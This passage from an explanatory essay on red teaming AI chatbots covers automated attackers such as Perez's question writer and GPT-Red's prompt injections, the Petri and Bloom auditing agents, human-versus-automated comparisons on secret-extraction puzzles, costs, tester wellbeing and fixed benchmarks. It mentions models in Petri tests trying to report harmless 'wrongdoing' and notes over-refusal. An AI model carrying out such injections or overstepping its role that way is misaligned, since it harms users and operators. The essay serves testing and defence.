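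Once red teaming has found a failure, sampling could help estimate how often it occurs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports precise estimates of error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, obtained by concentrating on the inputs most likely to cause errors and correcting for that selection. Williams and colleagues suggest something similar for real conversations. At the furniture shop, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would probably include none about fixing a bookcase to the wall, since only one in 10,000 is. But once a tester has found that failure, the shop can pick 200 past conversations on the subject from its records and replay them. If 90% go wrong, the shop can expect about nine such failures in every 100,000 conversations.

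## Can language models replace human testers?

Finding a rare failure can take tens of thousands of attacks, and people produce them slowly. Anthropic's crowdworkers took about eight months to make 38,961. In another study published in 2022, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had a language model write half a million questions to test a chatbot.

### One model asks, another answers

The method repeats three steps: a language model writes test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and Gopher also wrote the questions. The researchers gave Gopher the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and the number 1, and let it continue the list. The classifier marked 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%, as offensive.

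Perez and colleagues then tried three ways of improving the question writer:

- They put five earlier questions into the list as examples, favouring ones that had drawn offensive replies. More of the new questions succeeded, and they stayed about as varied.
- They trained the writer further on the questions that had worked. This succeeded about as often as giving examples, but the questions became less varied.
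- They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the writer when the classifier rated a reply as probably offensive. In the most aggressive version, over 40% of questions succeeded, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". The writer had discovered that the chatbot often said something nasty when asked what it would do if nobody could see it.

This loss of variety happens because rewarding average success pushes the writer towards its single best question. Suppose questions about invisibility succeed 60% of the time and questions about jokes 30%. A writer that asks equal numbers of each succeeds 45% of the time, while one that asks only about invisibility succeeds 60%.

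To counter this, the researchers penalised the writer for moving away from the model it had been before reinforcement learning. If such training worked perfectly, the chance of writing a given question would end up proportional to

(original chance) × (1 − *r*)^(−(1 − *α*)/*α*),

where *r* is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive and *α* is the weight on the penalty. Compared with a question that has no chance of an offensive reply, one with *r* = 0.9 becomes about 32 times as likely as before when *α* is 0.4, and about 215 times when *α* is 0.3. A small change in the penalty can thus make a big difference. The flood of invisibility came at 0.3. At 0.4, the questions were about as varied and as successful as those that crowdworkers had written for Xu and colleagues' 2021 study.

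That comparison favours the model somewhat, because it had trained against this chatbot, while the crowdworkers had been attacking others. But the two kinds of tester found different things. About 36% of the human questions were offensive, compared with at most 19% of the model's, so the model relied less on rudeness to provoke the chatbot. The researchers also listed the 100 phrases most likely to make a reply offensive, and 37 of them never appeared in the human data.

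In most of the study, the testing model asked the chatbot one question per conversation. When they exchanged up to eight messages each, the chatbot's replies tended to become more offensive as the conversation continued.

### The classifier limits what the loop can find

If the furniture shop ran this loop with a classifier for offensive language, the writer's half a million questions might well include one about whether a tall bookcase needs fixing to the wall. The chatbot would politely say no, and the classifier would pass the reply. If the writer were trained with reinforcement learning, it would then learn to avoid the subject because the question earned no reward.

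A language model writes the inputs, but whoever supplies the classifier decides what counts as a failure, and so which quality the loop tests. The loop is therefore a form of directed red teaming with a very fast tester. It still depends on human judgement, because Perez and colleagues trained their classifier on labels from Xu's crowdworkers.

A single classifier can miss a lot. When the researchers used a simple program to search the same half million replies for any run of 13 words copied from Gopher's training data, they found 1,709 replies that contained one. In another experiment, they asked for phone numbers, and 3,206 of 100,000 replies included one. Some were real people's numbers, and others were helplines given out in the wrong context. In each case, a person had to think of the harm before the search for it could be automated.

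In one experiment by Perez and colleagues, the language model Gopher helped choose what to test. It listed 10,000 groups of people and wrote 100,000 question templates, which the researchers used to look for groups that a chatbot insulted unusually often. The chatbot was often offensive about majority groups such as white men, which the researchers might not have thought to check. They blamed this on the chatbot's prompt. However, Gopher's list also included gnomes and people who like brunch, and the researchers recommend having people review such results.

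### Getting machines to try something new

Later researchers tried to fix the lack of variety. OpenAI reported in 2024 that automated testers often either repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. One remedy is to reward a tester for novelty as well as success. Zhang-Wei Hong and others developed such a method. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, it covered a wider range of inputs than other automated methods and drew toxic replies from a chatbot that experts had given safeguards.

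Another remedy is to vary the goals. OpenAI had a model generate specific requests that fit an aim people had set. If the aim was to obtain illicit advice, for example, the model could suggest asking how to steal a car. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) instead requires variety and coverage in the search itself, and ranks the results by severity, novelty and other measures.

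All these methods need a way to measure how different two attacks are. A measure based on wording would treat an insult about shoes as different from an insult about hair, although a developer who had seen one would learn little from the other. The measure limits which attacks count as new, as the classifier does for harm.

If an automated tester accepts goals in ordinary language, an organiser can give it a new harm to look for without retraining it. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes such a tester, based on a small open model. Its designers used other models and automatic detectors to judge success, though they would have preferred human judges. They point out that recognising some of the unfamiliar harms takes specialist knowledge.

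The largest effort so far is GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI announced in July 2026. It mainly carries out prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The attacker trained against defending models that were learning at the same time (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). It earned a reward for a valid attack, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. When a defender learned to resist one kind of attack, the attacker had to find another. The training used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent commercial models.

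Early versions of the attacker, trained against only one defender, often settled on a narrow set of strategies, as Gopher had. Training against many defenders with different strengths helped, because no single attack beat them all. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that beat one didn't always work on the other eight, which suggests the attacker was targeting weaknesses specific to each model.

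GPT-Red also found a type of attack that its developers had never seen, though another research team discovered it at about the same time, so a model can invent new attack methods. But GPT-Red didn't choose new harms to test for, because each training scenario specified what the attacker could change and what counted as success.

### Agents that invent the situation

Auditing agents have more freedom. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to investigate. The auditor makes a plan, plays the user, and invents whatever the situation requires, such as a company's emails or a program's output. If an approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. The judge then scores the conversation on qualities such as deception and flattery, and picks out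 the worst examples for people to read.

A seed can determine much of what the auditor tests and how. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* gives an example in which the auditor must play someone near the start of a manic episode who doesn't realise it, and try to get the target to support irrational or destructive plans. The seed also encourages the auditor to rewind often. The auditor can choose details, such as a user who wants to sell a house to fund a perpetual-motion machine, but it can't switch to testing for bad medical advice.

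The first release had 111 seeds, which Anthropic tried on 14 models. The company acknowledged that this was too few to explore many unusual cases, and that using current models as auditors limits what the tests can find. In the tests, models sometimes tried to report supposed wrongdoing by the fictional companies they worked for, even when it was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water in the ocean. This isn't a clear case of an auditor finding a problem that nobody had thought of, because Anthropic had already described this kind of scenario for an earlier model, and its researchers designed the variations that showed what affected the behaviour.

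Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and describes how people write them. The team spends most of its effort thinking of possible behaviours and situations, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. It then tries out draft seeds, reads the resulting conversations, and rewrites any seeds that the auditor handled badly.

Many of these revisions reduced the auditor's freedom. When a seed was vague, the auditor tended to fill the gaps with implausible details, which could reveal the test to the target. Anthropic's researchers added names, places and background so that the auditor had less to invent. They also had another model send unrealistic messages back for rewriting. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47.3%. The changes also made some of the temptations in the scenarios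 so subtle that the target missed them.

Realism remains a weakness of tests run by language models. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) scored how well Petri's audits could pass for real programming work. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8%. Human testers have an advantage, at least in ordinary conversation, because they don't have to imitate a person.

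Petri's scores also depend on which seeds people write. Anthropic warns that their absolute values depend on how many seeds could bring out each behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". The scores are better for comparing models tested on the same seeds. Similarly, in a simulation by Feffer and colleagues, the area of harm named in the instructions mattered nearly as much as the model under attack.

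A newer tool, Bloom, leaves more of the design to models. A person describes a behaviour, such as flattery or self-preservation, and Bloom produces both the seeds and the dimensions on which a judge scores the results, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*.

| Decision | Perez's question writer | Petri | Bloom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which quality to probe | Person, through the classifier | Person, in the seed | Person, in the description |
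| Which situation to create | Mostly the model | Person outlines it, auditor fills it in | Model |
| Which messages to send | Model | Auditor | Auditor |
| What counts as failure | Classifier | Judge, using dimensions that people wrote | Judge, using dimensions that a model wrote |

These tools are now a routine part of testing. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 to compare each new model's behaviour with other models' across simulated scenarios. The UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as independent of any AI company. In all these uses, people still choose most of the concerns to test, and the auditor turns them into a large number of conversations.

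### Who finds more?

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison by number of people. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website with puzzles about attacking AI systems. In a typical puzzle, the user tries to get a chatbot to reveal a secret it has been told to protect. Users could type their messages or write a program to send them, so "automated" here means sent by a program, whether or not a language model wrote the attacks.

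Users who relied on typing solved 47.6% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 69.5% for those who used any automation. Within the second group, people who combined typing and automation on the same puzzle solved 63.1%, while those who used only automation solved 76.9%.

Much of this advantage may come from persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones. Some of this difference comes from how the researchers sorted the sessions, because they began by labelling any session with over 1,000 messages as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. People who can write an attacking program may also be better at the puzzles.

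The difficulty of the puzzles probably doesn't explain the whole gap. People who used automation had a higher success rate than people working by hand on 25 of the 30 puzzles, and two puzzles had no manual solutions at all. But on many of the puzzles only a handful of people used automation, so the results for individual puzzles are weak evidence.

When people succeeded by hand, they were faster. Mulla and colleagues report a median difference of 5.2 times, although their medians of 1.5 and 11.6 minutes imply nearly eight. They caution that people are unlikely to write a program for a puzzle that takes two minutes. The same kind of selection could explain why the combined approach did worse than pure automation, if people turned to programs only after getting stuck. Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human ideas with automated searching, which is plausible, but their success rates don't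 show that it works better.

An earlier study had the opposite result. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared human testers with six automated methods on 240 harmful requests, and the people succeeded more often against all four defences tested. One defence held up better than another against the automated methods but was easier for people to break. A developer choosing between the two by automated testing alone would have picked the one that protected less well against skilled people. However, the human testers could take as many turns as they liked, and the researchers suggest limiting them to one in future work to see how much this mattered.

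Automated testers have improved a lot since then. Panfilov and colleagues cite evidence from 2025 that the most capable attacking models matched experienced human red teamers, and their own work suggests that people will fall behind as target models become more capable. OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

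This gap is large, but it is unclear exactly what the 13% measures. OpenAI's announcement calls it a share of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues describe the comparison as one of average attack success rates. If it is an average over everyone's attacks, the best human testers could have done far better. Wallace and colleagues also report that GPT-5.5, which had no special training for the task, did about as well as people when it had one attempt and couldn't test its attack first, and much better when it could test its attacks on the target. The first result suggests that the 13% represents ordinary competitors more than experts.

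Wallace and colleagues say the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people at everything, since people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it hasn't tried. It has had less training on long conversations, image-based attacks, and getting models to give forbidden advice. The Next Web's *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (2026) reports that human testers keep catching things it misses.

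### Why the comparison is hard

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions mix experts with beginners, so the average participant is a poor benchmark. It adds that counting attempts is misleading because a machine can make orders of magnitude more of them.

Suppose a specialist breaks a chatbot on the tenth attempt, after an afternoon's work, and a program breaks it on the five-thousandth, after four minutes. The specialist has the higher success rate per attempt, but the program is faster. Which is cheaper depends on the specialist's pay, the price of computing, and whether the comparison includes the cost of building the program. GPT-Red was very expensive to build, but OpenAI can spread that cost over every model it tests. A fair comparison would give each side the same budget and report results for the best human testers separately from the average.

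Success rates also don't measure how serious the failures are. On Crucible, a user either obtained the secret or didn't, and in OpenAI's comparison an attack either achieved its assigned goal or failed. This makes the results easy to check, but neither comparison tested whether people or machines are better at deciding which failures are worth looking for.

### The case for automating

Language models can run more tests than people can, but their repeatability may be more valuable. A human tester remembers the last campaign, gets tired and may not be available next year. An organiser can restart a program from scratch a hundred times, which provides the independent campaigns that Kaur's calculations require. And if the program has the same goals each time, a change in success rate between two versions of a chatbot can't be due to a change in the testers' interests. However, all hundred campaigns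 may miss the same kinds of failure.

Automated red teaming can also produce enough attacks to train a more robust model. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, then tried the human attacks from the 2025 competition on the finished model. None of them worked, though the judge wrongly marked one as a success. Training on automated attacks therefore appears to have helped against human attacks too. But the test reused attacks made against older models, and people attacking GPT-5.6 directly could have adapted to it.

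### The case for keeping people

People can notice a failure that nobody told them to look for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives an example from GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations. Red teaming revealed that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice in its replies. An automated loop that checked transcripts for offensive words would not have caught this.

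Models used as testers may also share the weaknesses of the models they test. Perez and colleagues warn that biases from training data affect both the model that writes the questions and the classifier that judges the answers. In their study, both of these and the target were versions of Gopher. A model that has never learned that tall bookcases fall on children is unlikely to write questions about them, and it won't flag a bad answer. Using models from several companies would help, but they learn from much of the same text, while a parent or a pharmacist brings knowledge from elsewhere.

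*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that automation could make it harder for people to develop these skills. If programs run all the routine attacks, new testers have fewer chances to learn, and a developer may later struggle to find anyone who can check the programs' work.

A model may still be able to do open-ended red teaming. An organiser could give it the same vague instruction that human testers get, to make the chatbot do something the shop would regret, and let it choose the harm. Today's models know far more about furniture, law and medicine than Gopher did. To find out whether they choose well, the shop could give the same instruction and budget to a group of people and to several models, then ask outside judges to count the distinct problems and rate the seriousness of each without knowing which tester found it. Until someone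 has done this for the relevant kind of product, a developer has good reason to automate the search for known harms and keep paying people to look for others.

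## What does red teaming cost, and can its findings be reused as a fixed test?

Paying people to attack a chatbot can cost less than one might expect. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The 38,961 attacks make up about 7,800 sets, so if every worker had earned that rate, wages would have totaled between $58,000 and $74,000, or $1.50 to $1.90 an attack. Ganguli and colleagues put the cost of the crowdworkers at $60,000 or more. They found that workers could finish at least two sets an hour, so the attacks took at most about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years' work for one full-time employee.

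Wages were a small part of the cost. The researchers estimated that engineers' time and the computing needed to train and run the models raised the total at least tenfold, to $600,000 or more. A second exercise could reuse the interface and perhaps some of the models, but would still need new attacks.

### Fees and prizes

Specialists charge more. Gray Swan paid security professionals $2,000 for ten hours, or $200 an hour, about ten times what Anthropic's crowdworkers earned. At that rate, the seven hours or more that UK AISI's experts needed to break one system would cost at least $1,400. A large developer can easily afford that, so finding people with the right knowledge is probably harder than paying them.

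Competitions cost the organiser much less per attempt. Gray Swan's first, held in September and October 2024, offered $40,000 in prizes and drew about 100,000 attempts from 631 people. In October 2026 the company announced a $300,000 challenge, which its *Latest News* describes as having the largest prize pool ever.

| Exercise | Paid to testers | Attacks | Paid per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2021–22 | $58,000–74,000 | 38,961 | $1.50–1.90 |
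| Kim and colleagues' 20 testers | $760 | 82 | $9.27 |
| Gray Swan's first competition, 2024 | $40,000 | 100,000 | $0.40 |
| Gray Swan's AI agent competition, 2025 | $171,800 | 1.8 million | $0.10 |

These attacks aren't equivalent. The testers recruited by Kim and colleagues averaged almost seven exchanges per attack, and their $38 each also covered training, surveys and an interview. The table also leaves out the cost of the organisers' own staff.

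Competitions look cheap largely because most competitors are unpaid. In the 2025 competition, Gray Swan paid cash prizes to 161 of almost 2,000 competitors, averaging about $1,070 per winner. Prizes also influence what people look for. Gray Swan rewarded the number of successful attacks and the first success against a particular model, and it gave a separate prize for finding models that refused harmless requests. The separate prize is a good idea because counting only successful attacks makes a model that refuses too much look better than it is.

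### What the work does to testers

Red teamers have to read, and often ask for, material that most people would rather avoid. Before their exercise, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed professionals who had worked on the safety of people exposed to harmful content at large technology companies. They warned testers clearly about the content they might see, told them to stay within their own tolerance for risk, and encouraged breaks for a walk or a cup of tea. The reviewers who later read and rated the attacks had more protection. They could preview a conversation and skip it, earned at least $20 an hour regardless of how many they read, and shared a chat channel with one another and the researchers.

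Ganguli and colleagues report that testers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions, but the figures they publish come from the reviewers, not the people who wrote the attacks. Fifteen reviewers sent in 49 responses, rating ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). "Upset" averaged 0.31 and "ashamed" 0.24. Positive feelings weren't very strong either, with "attentive" averaging 1.73 and "inspired" 0.92, though some reviewers added comments such as "These tasks are so fun". The survey was optional, and anyone who found the work distressing could have stopped before receiving it.

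In a later, less reassuring study, Kim and colleagues measured how 20 graduates of regional universities felt before and after spending 45 minutes drawing out a language model's prejudice against people like them. The testers' distress and negative feelings rose sharply, and they came to think that others regarded their group less highly. Their personal self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five testers reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heart, and others felt drained and ashamed. Yet 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short, so a tester's enthusiasm doesn't prove that the work is harmless.

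The study had no comparison group and measured feelings immediately after the task. No tester later reported lasting distress, but the researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and people trained in counselling watched for distress during the sessions, so a less careful exercise could do more harm.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red teaming carries a psychological risk that content moderation doesn't, because red teamers have to play the person who wants the harmful content instead of only looking at what someone else has made. They cite indirect evidence from a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a learner they knew wasn't real and still showed physical signs of stress. The signs were weaker when the learner communicated only by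 text, which is closer to attacking a chatbot. They also cite interviews in which red teamers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. They suggest that red teamers borrow protective habits from actors, therapists and conflict photographers.

Many employers seem to offer red teamers little psychological support. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming, and found that most companies offered no formal support. One interviewee said his team gradually gave the testing of AI-generated pornography to women, because men who disliked it left or moved to other work and managers thought women were less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one workplace, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women.

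Nobody knows how common lasting harm is among testers. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or test content, but only nine of them did any red teaming. Until there is better evidence, it seems reasonable to treat testers at least as carefully as moderators.

Testers who can avoid upsetting topics may leave the most disturbing harms untested. Child abuse and sexual exploitation were among the less common topics in Anthropic's exercise, though the data can't show whether testers were avoiding them. A developer can hire people who already work on such subjects professionally. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes working with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and with specialists in extremism and elections.

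### Why developers keep findings to themselves

After paying for the attacks, a developer has to decide whether to let anyone else see them. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that most organisations have strong reasons not to. They listed the risks of publishing their own data:

- journalists or critics could pick out the worst replies and cause bad publicity;
- attackers could learn about weaknesses in systems already in use;
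- someone could train a deliberately harmful model on the conversations;
- readers could come across offensive text, or personal details that the filter had missed.

The third risk was plausible, since in June 2022 an independent researcher had trained a model on posts from a notoriously offensive message board, and later deployed it. Ganguli and colleagues released their attacks anyway, partly because few other groups could afford to collect so many. They first consulted academics and people from three other companies, but would have preferred a neutral forum for the decision.

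The release has proved useful to researchers such as Weidinger's group, which used it to compare the attacks with real conversations. Anthropic also risked less than most developers would today, because it hadn't yet released Claude, so nobody could use the attacks against its products. A company with millions of users has a stronger reason to fix a weakness before describing it.

Other motives for secrecy are harder to defend. An engineer at an online shopping company told Ren and colleagues that the company would aim to be "the second least compliant" in AI safety, since regulators were unlikely to single it out. A company with that aim has little reason to look for failures, let alone publish them. Another interviewee said clients were furious when testers found a flaw in a system's basic design, presumably because it would be expensive to change. Pendse and colleagues add that some companies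 require red teamers to keep their findings confidential.

A developer can release its instructions, the kinds of failure found and the number of attempts, while withholding the prompts that still work. This gives outsiders much of what they need to interpret a result, though they can't check whether the replies counted as harmful were in fact harmful.

### An exercise that nobody can repeat

Letting testers choose the tests raises the cost of red teaming, because an organiser can't repeat the same exercise on the next model. The original testers remember what worked, and new testers have different ideas. The developer has to pay all the wages again for a success rate that may not be comparable with the last one. Gray Swan publishes results on chemical weapons for 54 models. Running an exercise like Anthropic's on each of them would cost over $3 million in crowdworkers' wages alone.

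The usual way to reuse red teaming findings is to turn them into a fixed test. OpenAI's white paper on external red teaming (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists new safety measurements as a benefit of the practice. Anthropic describes a similar process in its work on national security and election risks. Experts first describe a threat and probe the model without a fixed procedure. As they learn what works, they standardise their prompts. A language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations, which the developer runs automatically.

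For the furniture shop's chatbot, the steps might be:

1. **Explore.** A tester discovers that the chatbot says a tall bookcase doesn't need fixing to the wall.
2. **Name the failure.** The shop decides what exactly went wrong. It could be bad advice about bookcases, about any furniture that can tip over, or about safety in general.
3. **Write the prompts.** Staff write a few questions about tall furniture, and a language model expands them to 300. They add questions about low coffee tables, so that a chatbot can't get full marks by telling everyone to fix everything to the wall.
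4. **Choose a judge.** A program marks each reply as safe or unsafe, and people check a sample of its decisions.
5. **Run the test.** Every new version of the chatbot answers each question several times.

The second step needs the most care. If the shop names the failure too narrowly, it may correct the advice on bookcases and never notice that the chatbot gives the same advice about wardrobes. If the name is too broad, the shop has to invent most of the test itself, and the tester's discovery adds little.

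The third step can make the test look more thorough than it is. If results on the 300 versions have a correlation of 0.1, the correction for related prompts divides 300 by 1 + 299 × 0.1, or about 30, so the shop has the equivalent of only about ten independent questions. Anthropic says that such variations "cover more surface area", which is true of the wording, but rewording a question about a bookcase won't reveal a problem with returns.

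### What the fixed test gains

The shop can now compare every version on the same questions, and the only expense is computing. Xu and colleagues did this on a small scale with their 180 stored conversations.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does it on a large one. The company uses public competitions as a source of attacks, includes them in benchmarks written by its researchers, and runs the benchmarks on new models. Two of the benchmarks measure how often an attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. These are some results from November 2026:

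| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data, where a model could learn the right response to each prompt without becoming safer in general. Privacy also prevents attackers from copying the items. But outsiders can't inspect them, and inspection has revealed serious faults in public tests. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues found a test that counted a request for dating app tips as harmful. Readers have to trust the company, which also sells software for blocking attacks. The items aren't completely private either, since a commercial model usually runs on its developer's servers, and the developer receives every prompt.

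### What the fixed test loses

Once the shop has written its 300 prompts, testers no longer choose what to test. The test contains what one person thought of on one occasion. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft distinguish red teaming from this kind of fixed test, insisting that it "is not safety benchmarking", although red teamers' findings can be used in a benchmark.

Some findings are also hard to turn into a fixed test. Such a test needs a judge that gives consistent verdicts, so its builders have reason to favour failures that everyone recognises. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines five fixed tests. It deliberately leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, because the right reply is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, because it depends heavily on context. This is a sensible way to begin an index, and the company plans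 to add such harms later. But testers who choose what to test are especially useful for noticing these harms, so a developer that keeps only the findings that are easy to score loses much of what it paid them to find.

A fixed test also becomes less useful over time, because developers repair the failures it contains and its attacks can't respond to the repairs. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, warns that doing well against attacks that don't adapt can give "a false sense of security". The talk also promotes Gray Swan's competitions as the remedy, so the speaker had an interest in the conclusion, but other evidence supports it. When OpenAI replayed human attacks from a 2025 competition against GPT-5.6, none of them worked. If two models both resist every stored attack, the test can't distinguish between them, and people who could see the models' replies might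 still break either one. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls competitions "a unique way to assess" security against attackers who adapt.

An old set of attacks is still useful. If the shop corrects the bookcase advice and the chatbot then passes all 300 questions, the shop can rerun them after later updates to check whether the bad advice has come back.

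### Repeated rounds

Dynabench, a website that Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, is meant to combine live testers with stable tests. The researchers use some of the questions that fooled a model to train a better one, and keep others as a fixed test. The better model becomes the target in the next round, so testers have to find new ways to fool it.

This restores only part of the testers' freedom, because people on Dynabench chose their own questions but worked on a task the researchers had set, such as reading comprehension or recognising hate speech. A red-team organiser who copied the method exactly would get new attacks, but only on concerns already identified. To discover new kinds of harm, the organiser would have to let testers choose their topics again in each round.

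Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend something similar for products: repeatedly attacking a system and repairing it. Gray Swan's 19 competitions since September 2024 also work as a series of rounds, because each can supply attacks for Gray Swan's benchmarks. One benchmark, which tests whether agents obey instructions hidden in what they read, has reached version 2.0. New versions keep a test difficult but make results harder to compare over time, so an organiser should run some older models on each new version while those models are still available.

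The furniture shop could hold an open-ended round once a year and run its fixed tests on every update in between. It should report the results for each round separately. Suppose the chatbot fails 2% of the 300 old prompts and half of the 100 prompts added in a new round. The combined failure rate would rise to 14%, even though nobody had changed the chatbot.
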